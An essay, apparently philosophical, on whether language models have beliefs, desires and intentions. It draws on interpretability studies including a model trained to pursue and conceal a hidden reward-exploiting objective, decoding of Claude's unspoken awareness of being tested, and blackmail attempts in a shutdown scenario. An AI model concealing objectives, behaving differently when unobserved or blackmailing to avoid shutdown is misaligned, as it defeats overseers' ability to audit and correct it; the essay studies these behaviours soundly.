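| The list order is reversed | Harbour | Harbour | Harbour | Park |

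The test works only if the assistant believes the new information. If it still recommends the Harbour after the price change, it may not care about price, or it may distrust the new figure. Testers can check by asking which hotel is cheaper, since the answer is a claim about hotels and not a self-report. They can also add a third hotel that pays a larger commission but is worse in every other respect. If the assistant recommends that one, the commission is by far the best explanation.

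A real model may have several wants of different strengths, or none that persists when a request is reworded. Goldstein and Levinstein think the crucial question is whether a model's outputs are stable enough to be best explained as promoting goals. They find models' behaviour in games suggestive but not decisive evidence of such stability.

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* notes that there is no established method for reliably attributing goals. The researchers had a language model find its way across a grid to a goal square and compared its moves with the best possible ones. Its performance varied with the grid's difficulty, but changes to the grid that kept the difficulty the same made little difference. The researchers also used probes to study how the model represented the grid internally, which helps in interpreting bad moves.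 A step away from the goal is evidence that the model doesn't want to reach it only if the model had the goal's position right. If it had misplaced the goal, the same step may show that it was trying to get there.

### The marks of desire

The hotel test relies on a single feature of desire, its link to action. Cappelen and Dever use a longer list from the philosopher Timothy Schroeder. A system that wants something typically:

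- does what it believes is likely to bring the thing about,
- takes pleasure in its seeming to be so, and displeasure in its seeming not to be,
- believes that it is good,
- attends to reasons for having it, and
- finds its attention captured by information about whether it is so.

Schroeder adds that systems tend to want what is good, what they need to survive and reproduce, and pleasure rather than pain.

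On this view, a system has desires if it shows enough of these marks, and no single mark is essential. That weakens the objection that language models can't want anything because they feel no pleasure. But the account doesn't specify how many marks are enough, so two people can agree on every observation about a model and still disagree about whether it wants anything.

The marks are also harder to check in a model than they look. Language models contain a mechanism called attention, by which the computation for one token draws on earlier tokens. It operates on every text, so its activity alone doesn't show that anything has captured the model's attention in Schroeder's sense. A better test would be to hide a remark about commissions in a long document on another subject and see whether the travel assistant uses it.

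The three tendencies help an interpreter predict people's desires before she has seen much of their behaviour. She can assume, for example, that a stranger would rather not be in pain. Evolution gave people and animals many of these desires, but a language model has a different history, so an interpreter who assumes that it wants to survive is guessing. She can test the guess by offering the model choices that affect whether it keeps running, and *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* suggests experiments of this kind.

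### What an intention adds to a desire

People can want incompatible things, such as eating cake and losing weight. They can also intend to do things they don't want to do. *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) gives exercise as an example, and quotes computer scientists Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque's definition of intention as "choice with commitment".

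Cohen and Levesque built on the work of Michael Bratman. In Bratman's account, an agent that intends to do something has to work out how to do it, rules out conflicting intentions, and keeps track of whether it is succeeding. But the agent doesn't have to intend every side effect it expects.

Suppose a coding agent frees up space on a full disk by deleting old files, including the only record of its own mistakes. To test whether it intended to destroy the record, testers could rerun the task with the record on a different disk, where deleting it frees no useful space. If the agent deletes it anyway, destroying the record was probably one of its aims. Testers could also restore the record once there is plenty of room and see whether the agent deletes it again, which it would have no reason to do if it only wanted space.

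The philosopher Iwan Williams looks for intentions inside the network instead. He explains his preprint *Intention-like representations in language models?* in an interview, AITEC Philosophy Podcast's *#26 Iwan Williams*. Leaning heavily on Bratman, he lists five marks:

- Directive function. A belief that there is beer in the fridge should change to fit the fridge, whereas an intention to put beer there should change the fridge.
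- Distality. An intention can concern the distant future, such as retirement.
- Abstraction. An intention to get a well-paid job leaves open which job.
- Commitment. An intention settles on one of several incompatible options, and the agent doesn't reopen the question without a reason.
- Planning. An intention leads the agent to adopt means to its end and to avoid other intentions that would get in the way.

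Williams then applies these marks to two kinds of internal representation that researchers had already found.

### Function vectors

Eric Todd and colleagues studied how models pick up a task from examples. Given the pairs "rich, poor", "young, old" and "big, small", followed by "up", a model will usually continue with "down", without being told to give opposites. The researchers looked for the attention heads (the components that carry information between tokens) that contributed most to such answers. They averaged each of these heads' outputs over many prompts of the same kind, then added the averages to get a list of numbers called a function vector.

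They then gave a model the single word "common", with no examples, and added the vector for opposites to its activations. The model produced "rare". Other tasks, such as translating English to Spanish and naming a country's capital, have their own vectors. A function vector therefore resembles an intention in one way, since it represents a task and activating it makes the model perform that task.

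The function vector researchers extract depends partly on their method. In *Fast & Faithful Function Vectors*, Pham, Segeler and colleagues (2026) varied how they chose attention heads and applied the vector, and found that a different way of choosing heads made the vectors substantially more accurate. If a function vector lacks some mark of intention, the model may still have a state with that mark that the method failed to isolate.

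### Choosing the rhyme before writing the line

Williams's other candidate comes from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), a study of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model received the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and wrote a second line comparing his hunger to a starving rabbit's. It could have written this line word by word and looked for a rhyme only at the end, or chosen "rabbit" first and written towards it.

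To find out, the researchers replaced parts of the network with simpler components trained to give nearly the same outputs using far fewer active units. They called these units features and labeled each one by when it was active and what it affected. They could then trace how features influenced one another to produce a word. Output features are those that promote a particular output.

An output feature for "rabbit" was active at the end of the first line, before the model began the second. When the researchers suppressed it, the model ended the second line with a different rhyme, "habit". When they also injected a feature for "green", the model wrote a line that led up to "green". The interventions worked only at the line break. So the model had represented the final word in advance, and this representation shaped both the ending and the words before it.

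*What's the plan?* (2026) examined how general this is, using simpler methods on many models. It found that adding a direction to a model's activations could change the rhyme the model produced, or its answer to a question. This shows that a model can use such a signal when someone supplies it, but not that it relies on a signal it produces itself.

*Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) tested reliance more directly in three families of open models. Probes could read the coming rhyme at the line break in all three families, and more clearly in larger models. Ma and Rui then swapped activations between runs to see which ones the output depended on. Only Gemma-3-27B relied on the information at the line break.

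*(How) Do LLMs Plan in One Forward Pass?* proposes a strict definition, under which a model plans only if the same representation helps to cause both the planned word and an earlier passage that prepares for it. Some models meet this condition in simple cases, such as when a feature for "accountant" also makes them write "an" instead of "a". In couplets, models often identified a rhyme early, but even large ones seldom planned far ahead. The "rabbit" rhyme in Claude 3.5 Haiku's poem is therefore good evidence about that model and that poem, but weak evidence about language models in general.

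### Which marks of intention are met

Williams calls the result mixed. According to the abstract on PhilPeople's *Iwan Williams* page, models have representations that are intention-like in "many— perhaps surprising—respects".

| Mark | Function vectors | Output features |
|---|---|---|
| Directive function | Plausible, with reservations | Plausible, with reservations |
| Distality | Fairly strong, over short stretches of text | Fairly strong, over short stretches of text |
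| Abstraction | Fairly strong | Fairly strong |
| Commitment | Weak | Weak |
| Planning | Little studied | Fairly strong |

Intended effects can be more or less distant. The evidence covers effects at least ten tokens later, which is far less distant than the effects people consider when they plan years ahead. The case for planning rests on the couplet, where a feature for "rhymes with *it*" activated the one for "rabbit", much as a goal leads a person to choose a way to achieve it.

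His reservations about directive function come from training. A model first learns by predicting text that other people wrote, where a "rabbit" feature only has to help predict the author's next rhyme. The feature would then be closer to a belief about the text than to an intention to write something. If a state's function is the effect that training selected it for, perhaps only models also trained on text they generated themselves have states whose function is to direct what they write. A similar problem arises within a single conversation, because a model produces nothing while it reads a prompt, so a feature active then may only describe what the model is reading.

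Williams finds the largest gap in commitment. At the end of the first line, features for "habit" and "grab it" were active alongside the one for "rabbit", and all of them influenced what came next. The system draws each word at random in proportion to its probability, so in ten attempts the model might write "rabbit" seven times and something else three times. The features seem more like competing desires than a decision. A person may want to spend the same week in Denmark and in Thailand, but she can't sensibly intend to do both.

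*Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* objects that people also keep alternatives open. Someone planning a picnic may choose a park near a café in case it rains, so her backup plan affects how she carries out her main one. Perhaps "habit" is the model's backup plan in the same way.

The picnic example is a fair warning against reading too much into rival features, but a person with a backup plan also has a preferred plan. The picnicker will go to the café only if something goes wrong, whereas the model may write "habit" on one run in several even when nothing has gone wrong. The objection would be stronger if researchers found that one option dominated until an obstacle appeared. They could test this by forcing an awkward word into the middle of the line. A writer committed to "rabbit" would try another way of ending the line with it before choosing a different word.

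A commitment might also exist outside any single activation. If a model writes in its reasoning that it will end on "rabbit", that sentence is part of its input at every later step. Models that work through long tasks now often write down a plan, follow it and revise it when a step fails. This is much closer to what Bratman described than the sceptical view in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024), which was reasonable when it appeared. On that view, models may coordinate briefly within a session but lack long-term planning and the sustained, nested intentions of, say, a professor giving a lecture. Researchers can check whether a written plan controls a model's work by editing the plan partway through.

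### A model trained to have a hidden objective

Researchers can get around the lack of labels by training a model to have a known goal and seeing whether other people can find it. Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues did this in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025).

The objective involved reward models, which score a language model's answers during training as a stand-in for human judgement. A language model can learn to exploit errors in these scores. To instill the objective, the researchers first trained the model on invented documents describing dozens of errors that reward models supposedly make, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit some of these errors, but not others. They also trained it not to admit what it was doing.

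Four teams who knew nothing about the objective investigated the model. Three could examine its internal workings and training data, and all three found the objective. They used features in the activations, prompts meant to provoke odd behaviour, and searches of the training data. The fourth team could only talk to the model and did not find the objective. Later audits have also used text decoded from activations.

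The model usually concealed the objective when asked about it directly. A chatbot normally writes only the assistant's side of a conversation, but when the researchers had this one write the user's side as well, it sometimes revealed the objective. That text is useful evidence, though it isn't clearly a self-report, because the model was writing as someone else.

The best evidence that the model wanted high scores, and hadn't just learned habits like putting chocolate in recipes, is that it also exploited scoring errors that it had only read about in documents and that its training had never rewarded. A collection of separate habits wouldn't explain this. A desire for high scores would, because the documents gave the model new beliefs about how to get them, and the belief-desire-action principle predicts that it would act on those beliefs.

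This evidence isn't conclusive. The documents may have directly taught the model that systems like it behave in these ways, and it may have imitated the description. It is also odd for a model seeking high scores to add chocolate to an ordinary user's recipe when no reward model is grading the answer. Either the model believes that a reward model is grading it, or the behaviour no longer depends on the score.

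A useful further test would be to change only the model's belief. Researchers could train the model on new documents reporting that reward models now penalise chocolate, without mentioning how any language model behaves. A model that wants high scores should then leave chocolate out, while one that adds it out of habit should keep adding it. Researchers could also convince the model that nobody will score a particular answer.

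The result can be a learned disposition and still be a desire, because on many theories desires are dispositions, and people learn many of theirs. If the disposition produces the same few behaviours whatever the model believes, "want" is a loose summary of them. An interpretationist has good reason to take the word literally if the disposition leads the model to choose new means as its beliefs change. A representationalist would also require an internal state that represents high scores and drives all of these choices, so that suppressing it would stop them together.

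### Features labelled "deception" and "sycophancy"

Interpretability researchers sometimes report a feature for deception, or for sycophancy, which means telling people what they want to hear. Such a feature does not by itself show that the model is planning to deceive someone.

A feature's label usually summarises the texts in which the feature is most active, and these may include spy novels, warnings about fraud and arguments against lying. When Claude seemed to suspect that the scenario about Kyle was meant to manipulate it, a feature labelled "manipulation" might well have been active, even though the tester would have been manipulating Claude and not the other way round.

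A model may represent a user's actual aim without acting on it. *They Infer What You Meant* (2026) studied messages in which the user's aim differed from the literal meaning of the words. Probes could read the aim from the model's activations several layers before it affected the output, and in many cases the model's ordinary answer did not act on it. Steering along a closely related direction made the model respond to the aim after all.

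Suppose researchers amplify a "deception" feature and find that the model starts making false statements. This shows that the feature can cause falsehoods, but the model might be playing a dishonest character in a story or have become worse at recalling facts. A model that intended to deceive would try to give its listener a false belief. It should choose whichever statement is most likely to mislead her, even a true one, and try something else if she isn't fooled.

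Sycophancy can be tested the same way. A model that praises a bad poem may want the poet's approval, may praise users' work out of habit, or may think the poem is good. Testers can check whether it thinks the poem is good by asking for its opinion when someone else wrote it. They can then have the poet say that she admires harsh critics. A model that wants her approval should become harsh, while one that praises out of habit will keep praising.

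## How can researchers say that a model believed something it never said?

Researchers must already suspect what to look for before they can test a model for sycophancy or deception, or train a probe. A natural language autoencoder, the tool behind the claim about Kyle, can be used without such a suspicion. It produces an English description of whatever an activation contains, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concluded from such descriptions that Claude held a belief it had not stated.

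### Turning an activation into text and back

An autoencoder is a network that learns to compress its input and then rebuild it. Here the compressed form is text. Besides an unchanged copy of the model under study, the tool uses the two trained copies already mentioned, a verbalizer that writes the text and a reconstructor that works back from it. Training repeats four steps:

1. Run the unchanged copy on some text and record an activation *h*, usually from a layer about two-thirds of the way through the network.
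2. Have the verbalizer write a passage about *h*, of up to about 500 tokens.
3. Have the reconstructor produce *ĥ*, an estimate of *h*, from the passage alone.
4. Adjust the reconstructor to bring *ĥ* closer to *h*, and reward the verbalizer for passages that lead to close estimates.

Both networks therefore learn to reduce the same loss, the average squared distance between the original activation and the estimate:

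loss = average of ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖²

The researchers report this as the share of variance explained, where *h̄* is the average activation:

share explained = 1 − loss / (average of ‖*h* − *h̄*‖²)

A reconstructor that always returned the average activation *h̄* would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. If activations lie at an average squared distance of 0.5 from *h̄* and the estimates have an average squared error of 0.15, the score is 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.7. The finished tools score between 0.6 and 0.8.

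An untrained copy of the model writes nonsense when it receives an activation in place of a word, so the researchers first trained both networks on summaries by another model, Claude Opus 4.5. They had shown Claude texts that broke off partway and asked it what a language model would be thinking about at that point. This stage alone brought the score to between 0.3 and 0.4. During the main training, a penalty for straying too far from the earlier writing style helped keep the passages readable.

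### Why a false description can give a good reconstruction

The reconstructor needs text that distinguishes one activation from another. A false sentence can do this as well as a true one if the verbalizer and the reconstructor use it consistently. Suppose the verbalizer wrote "the model suspects a test" for every activation recorded during a multiple-choice question. The reconstructor would learn to associate that sentence with multiple-choice questions, and the score would rise even if the model suspected nothing.

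The researchers checked whether the two networks had developed a private code, hidden in the choice or order of words. Rewording the passages would destroy such a code, but paraphrasing them, shuffling their parts or translating them into French lowered the score only slightly, so the ordinary meaning of the words seems to carry most of the information. This makes a private code unlikely, but it doesn't rule out a consistent mistake, because the sentence about suspecting a test would survive translation even if it were wrong.

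The tool does produce false claims. For a text on Korean history, its output included a false claim that the text mentioned the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, a royal chronicle. False claims remained about as common throughout training, even as reconstruction improved. On average, deleting a true claim from a passage worsened the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to show whether any single claim was true. Claims that recurred at several neighbouring tokens were more reliable.

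All of these comparisons concern statements about the input text, which anyone can check by reading it. A statement from the tool that Claude suspects a test can't be checked this way, because there is no comparable text to read.

### Counting the transcripts that show awareness

To measure awareness in a transcript, the researchers picked 50 random tokens from Claude Opus 4.6's responses and decoded the activation at each into a passage of text. Another language model judged whether each passage referred to a test. If any did, the researchers counted the whole transcript as showing awareness. Two of the researchers graded 186 passages by hand and agreed with the judge on 97% of them.

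By this measure, according to Anthropic, Claude showed awareness of being tested on 26% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of programming tasks. It also showed awareness in 16% of tests of whether it would do something destructive while coding, such as deleting important files, though it never mentioned a test in any of them. The figure was under 1% in real conversations on claude.ai. It exceeded 5% in ten of the sixteen sets of tests, and in seven of those ten Claude never said that it was being tested.

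The 26% figure depends heavily on the number of tokens sampled, so it doesn't mean that Claude was 26% sure. If the 50 passages were independent, a 0.6% chance per passage would be enough to flag 26% of transcripts, because 1 − 0.994<sup>50</sup> ≈ 0.26. With 200 passages, the same chance would flag about 70%. Fraser-Taliente's group calls the rule arbitrary and uses the figures only to compare sets of transcripts.

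### Testing a measure of something nobody can observe

Nobody can compare these figures with Claude's actual beliefs. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues accept this and ask instead whether the measure rises and falls when the beliefs should do so.

Psychologists have the same problem with traits such as anxiety, which no single observation can establish. In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955), Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl proposed judging a measure of such a trait by whether its scores match what a theory of the trait predicts, a method they called construct validation. One of their examples was a questionnaire about attitudes to the church, on which churchgoers scored differently from people who stayed away. Churchgoing is an imperfect sign of the attitude, since some people go to please their families, but there would have been good reason to distrust the questionnaire if the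 two groups had scored alike.

The comparison between tests and real conversations works the same way. If Claude can tell them apart at all, it should believe it is being tested more often in tests than in real conversations. The researchers made two further predictions.

They first rewrote the prompts in eleven sets of tests to make them look more like real requests. One original prompt was a chemistry question with four lettered options. In the new version, someone has just made a compound in the lab and wants help working out which of four substances it is. Decoded awareness fell or stayed the same in all eleven sets, though several of the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

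The researchers also used steering. They took the difference between Claude's activations for a prompt stating that it was being tested and for a matching prompt that did not, then added this difference to Claude's activations while it worked on six sets of tests. Claude's awareness of being tested rose in all six, and it fell when they subtracted the difference. This happened even on sets where Claude never mentioned a test.

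Cronbach and Meehl also wrote that when a prediction fails, the measure may not capture the trait, the theory about the trait may be wrong, or the experiment may have been a poor test of either. A prediction failed in the blackmail scenario, where Claude's own words showed awareness more often than the decoded text did. The researchers mostly blame the sampling, since a sample of 50 tokens can easily miss a remark in a response of several thousand. But sampling doesn't fully explain the gap, because they found no awareness even when they decoded tokens right next to Claude's remarks about a test. The tool therefore seems to miss some of the clearest cases, so a low figure is weak evidence that a model suspected nothing.

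### Noticing that something looks like a test

All three successful predictions have another explanation. Claude may detect features that are typical of tests, such as lettered options or an oddly convenient affair, without believing that anyone is testing it. A father helping his daughter revise for her driving theory exam can see that the questions are in exam format without thinking that he is taking the exam.

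On this reading, real conversations score lower because they seldom look like exams, and the rewritten prompts score lower because the rewriting removed the features that made them look like exams. Steering doesn't distinguish the two explanations any better, since a direction taken from a prompt about testing may represent testing as a topic rather than the belief that one is being tested.

The scoring rule makes this worry more serious. The judge counted a passage as showing awareness if it referred directly to a benchmark, so "Consistent with swebench task format" qualified even though it describes the format of a problem. The passage from the blackmail transcript, about a scenario designed "to manipulate me", is better evidence of belief because it concerns Claude's own situation. Combining both kinds of passage in one percentage hides this difference.

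In 1959 Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske argued that validating a measure also requires showing that it does not track other things it could be confused with. Researchers could separate what a prompt looks like from what Claude has reason to believe about it by using the document training that Slocum and colleagues used to implant false claims. The documents would report that Anthropic's testers always mention a bicycle in their messages, and that messages without one come from customers. The researchers would then decode activations for four kinds of prompt.

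| Prompt | Awareness if the measure follows appearance | Awareness if it follows belief |
|---|---|---|
| Exam question, bicycle | High | High |
| Exam question, no bicycle | High | Low |
| Ordinary request, bicycle | Low | High |
| Ordinary request, no bicycle | Low | Low |

The second and third rows would separate the two explanations. But training might simply make bicycles remind the model of tests. To check for this, the researchers could add a message, late in a conversation, saying that the testers gave up the bicycle rule last month. If the model believed that a bicycle meant a test, it would stop believing this after reading the message, whereas a mere association would probably remain. It would also help to give the model something to gain from knowing that it is being tested. For instance, the documents could say that testers prefer short answers, and the researchers could check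 whether the model's answers get shorter when decoded awareness is high.

### Editing the decoded text

The researchers also tested whether the words in a passage correspond to anything the model uses. They began with the carrot couplet, for which an earlier study had found that Claude 3.5 Haiku chose its rhyme in advance. The text decoded from Opus 4.6 at the end of the first line also mentioned a rabbit. In that text, they changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They had the reconstructor turn both versions into activations, then added the difference between the two to Claude's activation at that point.

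About half the time, Claude ended the couplet with a mouse or a house. One version compared the hunger to that of "a ferocious mouse". Others were garbled, with endings such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

Since the edited text contains the word "mouse", the edit may just have made Claude more likely to write that word. A second experiment avoids this problem. The instructions to Claude included a formula that rewarded even numbers, and the user then asked for a random odd number. Claude almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the text decoded from one token of the instructions and steered Claude with the difference between the two versions. This made odd answers more common, and steering in a random direction had less effect. Neither word is a number, so the edit seems to have changed how Claude treated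 the incentive.

The blog post *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* calls this the strongest causal evidence in the paper. But the evidence is fragile, because changing the size of the reward greatly changed how often Claude gave even numbers, and the behaviour apparently did not recur when the researchers tried the same prompt through Claude's public interface.

If the result is robust, the experiment shows that the reconstructor turns "penalty" into a direction that affects Claude in the right way. That counts against the kind of consistent mistake I described with multiple-choice questions, at least for this word. It is weaker evidence that the verbalizer described the original activation correctly, because researchers could insert "penalty" into a passage about anything. For the Kyle transcript, an informative version of the experiment would change "a constructed scenario" to "a real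 emergency" and test whether Claude becomes more willing to blackmail him.

### Hypotheses that other evidence can check

An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in another language. One user wrote late at night, in despair and drinking vodka, and the model replied in Russian. The decoded text suggested that the model had taken the user for a native Russian speaker, and references to Russian began before the word "vodka". The model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed the drink to champagne. In five such transcripts, each with a different language, the decoded text mentioned the reply's language well before the reply began and seldom mentioned other foreign languages.

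The researchers guessed that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with a reply left in the original language. They searched the training data and found some. This is a good result for the tool because the discovery it led to did not depend on trusting it.

It is less certain whether the model *believed* that the user was Russian. Faulty examples could also have taught it to prepare a Russian reply to certain kinds of message without forming any view about who wrote them. The two explanations predict different behaviour when the model has to answer in English. If the user asks for a helpline, a model that believes she is Russian should be more likely to suggest one in Russia.

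An older tool, the activation oracle, would have been less useful here. It is a model trained to answer questions about activations, using examples where researchers already know the answer, such as conversations that begin with a known instruction. Someone would have had to think to ask it about the user's native language. The wording of a question can also suggest an answer. When Fraser-Taliente's group built activation oracles, rewording a question shifted the oracles' scores by up to ten percentage points. When the group asked one about a response on bypassing electronic locks, it made up an explanation about making a brand name memorable.

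Other cases concern intentions. Claude had to do a sum whose answer was 491, using a calculator that the researchers had rigged to return 492. It reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The decoded text referred to deception, but only at the token where Claude gave its answer. The researchers concluded that Claude had noticed the mismatch but hadn't planned to deceive anyone. A separate method, which traces how features influence one another, showed that Claude had worked out the answer before calling the calculator and relied on that more than on the calculator's result. This supports the researchers' account of where 491 came from, but it is weaker evidence of why Claude didn't mention the discrepancy. The timing of the reference to deception is also weak evidence of Claude's reasons, because the tool misses so much.

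### Finding the hidden objective

The model trained to exploit errors in reward models can be used as a test because the answer is already known. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had an AI agent investigate the model, and counted an attempt as successful if the agent discovered that the model knew its odd habits exploited documented errors. Without access to the training data, agents succeeded in 12% to 15% of attempts with a natural language autoencoder and in less than 3% with other tools.

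That is an improvement, though the agents still failed most of the time. When they could search the documents that had taught the model about the errors, a plain keyword search worked well and the autoencoder added nothing. Developers auditing a real model may not know which documents to look for, or there may be none, so the harder condition, without access to those documents, is probably more realistic.

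The successes also don't clearly show what the model was thinking. The verbalizer began as a copy of the model under investigation, so its weights already contained what the documents had taught. When it received an activation from a recipe with chocolate in it, it might have detected only the chocolate and mentioned reward models because of what its own weights contained. An auditor could still use that output to learn what training had taught the model, but it wouldn't establish whether the model had reward models in mind while writing the recipe.

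### Is the decoded text a self-report?

The verbalizer's output could be taken for a self-report, because the verbalizer starts as a copy of Claude. The activation causes the text, and a different activation would usually produce a different text. A grounded report must depend in this way on the state it describes.

But the verbalizer is by now a different network, instructed to act as an AI researcher describing someone else's activation. Nothing it writes enters the conversation with Kyle, so Claude can't confirm or correct it. A neurologist who looked at a scan of her twin sister's brain and wrote "I am frightened" might be right about her sister, but her sister would not have said anything.

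The wording also comes partly from training. *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* objects that the inner monologue gets its voice from the first stage of training, in which Opus 4.5 imagined what a language model would be thinking. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases, which they tried to limit by using mostly ordinary texts and few conversations at that stage. A phrase such as "this feels like" is therefore poor evidence that Claude felt anything, or that its activation represented Claude as the one being manipulated.

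The separation between the two networks has an advantage. A model could hide its suspicions by lying when asked, but the verbalizer is rewarded for describing the activation fully, regardless of what the model under study would disclose. This protection would weaken if developers used the decoded text to train that model, because they might then reward activations that only look harmless when decoded.

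### Words the model is ready to say

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, look for unspoken contents without training a second network. They calculate which words an activation makes a model more likely to say, either immediately or later. For each layer, they measure how a small change in each number of the activation would change the numbers in the final layer, and average the results over many positions in a thousand texts:

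*J* = average of ∂*h*<sub>final</sub>/∂*h*

Multiplying an activation by *J* and applying the model's usual last step gives every word in the model's vocabulary a score. *J* is averaged over many texts because an activation may promote a word in one text for reasons peculiar to that text. The highest-scoring words are therefore those that the activation tends to promote across many contexts. The method is called the Jacobian lens, after the mathematical name for a table of rates of change like *J*.

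In one example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed a sentence about the number of legs on "the animal that spins webs". The word "spider" ranked high in the model's middle layers, though it appeared in neither the sentence nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. The model had therefore used its representation of "spider" to reach its answer.

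The lens provides a partial check on the autoencoder, because it has no verbalizer that could make things up. The results are mixed:

- At the start of Claude's turns in a large set of audit transcripts, the researchers scored how strongly the lens favoured "fictional" and "simulation". Positions where decoded text had shown awareness scored higher than other positions about 85% of the time. The scores also responded as expected to steering and to more realistic prompts.
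- In the model with the hidden objective, "reward" or "bias" was often among the top 25 words at the start of a reply, even to questions unrelated to its habits. Neither word appeared in a normal model. The objective does seem to be present in the activations, and not just in the verbalizer's memory.
- In the Russian case, the lens found no words specific to Russian before "vodka" at the layer the researchers compared. The decoded text may have been wrong about the early positions, or the lens may have missed what was there.

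The first result makes it less likely that the verbalizer invented Claude's awareness of tests. It doesn't rule out that Claude only notices what tests look like, since "fictional" and "simulation" could reflect that too.

The blackmail scenario gives better evidence. As Sonnet 4.5 read the emails, before it had written anything, "fake" and "fictional" appeared among the top words. The researchers ran six versions of the scenario 30 times each, both normally and with the directions for these and about two dozen related words removed. The model mentioned a test in its reasoning in 71% of the ordinary runs but in only 3% of the altered ones. It attempted blackmail in none of the 180 ordinary runs and in 13 of the 180 altered ones, where it treated the shutdown as real in its reasoning.

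So the recognition influenced what Claude did, in the way one would expect if Claude believed the scenario was a test. But Claude mostly stated this recognition openly, so the result is only indirect evidence about silent cases such as the Kyle transcript. Words like "fake" also have other uses, so removing them may have affected Claude's judgement more generally. Removing the same number of unrelated words would help to test this. In the other 167 altered runs, Claude still did not attempt blackmail, usually because it thought blackmail was wrong.

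The lens also produces only separate words, so "fake" might apply to Kyle, to the emails or to something Kyle said. Chalmers raised the same difficulty about *kill* and *humans*. The autoencoder produces whole sentences, which can express a belief, but it may have invented them.

### What the model uses but could not report

A model can also use information that is not in this reportable form. The researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish and replaced the direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French". When asked, the model said the passage was in French and named Victor Hugo as a famous author in that language, but when asked to continue the passage, it wrote fluent Spanish.

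It is hard to say what the altered model believed about the passage, because it answered as if the passage were French but wrote fluent Spanish, as if the passage were Spanish. A person with certain kinds of brain damage may likewise reach accurately for an object she says she cannot see. Treating the model's answers as decisive would mean ignoring its writing. An interpretationist might instead attribute each belief to the model only on the tasks where that belief predicts what the model does.

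The reportable part of an activation is also small, never more than 10% of the variance in the layers that the researchers studied. An autoencoder that explains 60% to 80% of the variance leaves 20% to 40% unexplained, so a passage could in principle score well and still omit the entire reportable part.

Asking a question can make information reportable. In another experiment, Claude continued a text whose lines were all about the same length, and it broke its own lines at roughly the right place. No numbers appeared among the top words. When the researchers asked how long a line was, numbers appeared at twenty positions in the text and Claude answered "46". Replacing numbers in the forties with numbers in the sixties changed that answer to 65, but the same replacement did not affect where Claude broke its lines.

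This is a problem for the view that a model believes something if it would report it when asked. By that standard, Claude believed that the line had 46 characters while it was continuing the text, even though it only put the number into a form it could report because it was asked. A readout taken before anyone asks avoids this problem. For example, "fake" ranked among the top words while Sonnet 4.5 was still reading the emails.

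## When is a model's report about itself good evidence?

Researchers could also ask Claude, after the scenario with Kyle ended, whether it had thought the scenario was a test. How strong the answer was as evidence would depend on what produced it. Psychologists studying the same problem in people have found that someone can give a sincere, detailed explanation of a choice she never made.

### What people get wrong about themselves

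In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people often have no direct knowledge of what causes their behaviour. In one of their studies, 52 shoppers compared four pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row and said which was best. The pairs were identical, but 40% chose the pair on the far right and only 12% the one on the far left. None mentioned position as a reason, and when asked whether it might have influenced them, nearly all said no.

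Nisbett and Wilson thought that people explain their behaviour mostly by working out a plausible cause. In several experiments, outsiders who had only heard about a situation gave much the same explanations as the people who had been in it, and made the same mistakes. Someone who could observe the causes of her own choice should be able to explain it better than an outsider.

Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues found a more dramatic failure in 2005, which they called choice blindness. They showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women and asked which woman was more attractive. The experimenter handed participants the photograph they had chosen and asked why they had chosen it. On three of the fifteen pairs, he used sleight of hand to give them the other photograph instead. Participants noticed the swap immediately on 13% of these trials, and on no more than 26% when counting suspicions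 they voiced later. One participant explained his choice by saying he liked earrings, although the woman he had chosen wore none.

Critics accepted that people confabulate but disputed the extent. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued in 1980 that people report fairly accurately what they are attending to, as when they think aloud while solving a puzzle, but go wrong when asked about things they never attended to. Ben Newell and David Shanks later argued that the shoppers may have been right to say they chose stockings for their quality. If they looked at the stockings from left to right and kept the latest pair unless an earlier one seemed better, quality decided their choice and position affected only the order of the comparisons. When Claire Petitmengin and colleagues repeated the photograph experiment in 2013, an interviewer helped some participants carefully describe how they had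 chosen, and those participants detected 80% of the swaps.

Nisbett and Wilson accepted that people know a lot about what they are feeling, attending to and planning. They questioned people's reports of causes. A model that says "I think this is a test" is reporting a state. If it says "I left Kyle alone because I thought it was a test", it is also reporting a cause, and the evidence from people gives more reason to doubt reports of that kind.

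### Reports as data

Dennett, whose intentional stance treats a system as a rational agent, also proposed heterophenomenology, a way to use reports without trusting them. Researchers record what a subject says, interpret it as an account of how things seem to her, and leave open whether it is true. Dennett compared the result to a novel, since readers can agree about what happens in a story without believing it. The experimenter's record shows that the man who praised the earrings didn't choose that woman, but it does seem to him that he did, and psychologists have to explain why.

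Researchers can treat a model's statement "I thought this was a test" in the same way. But Dennett's interpreter assumes that the words express how things seem to the speaker, and whether a model's words do this is part of the dispute. It is more cautious to start from the assumption that the model produces this sentence under certain conditions, and then try to identify them.

Dennett imagined asking Shakey, a robot from the late 1960s, how it told boxes from pyramids. Its designers could have made it describe the digits it processed or the line drawings it computed from them, or just say that some things look like boxes. Its answer would depend on which of its internal processes they had connected to its speech.

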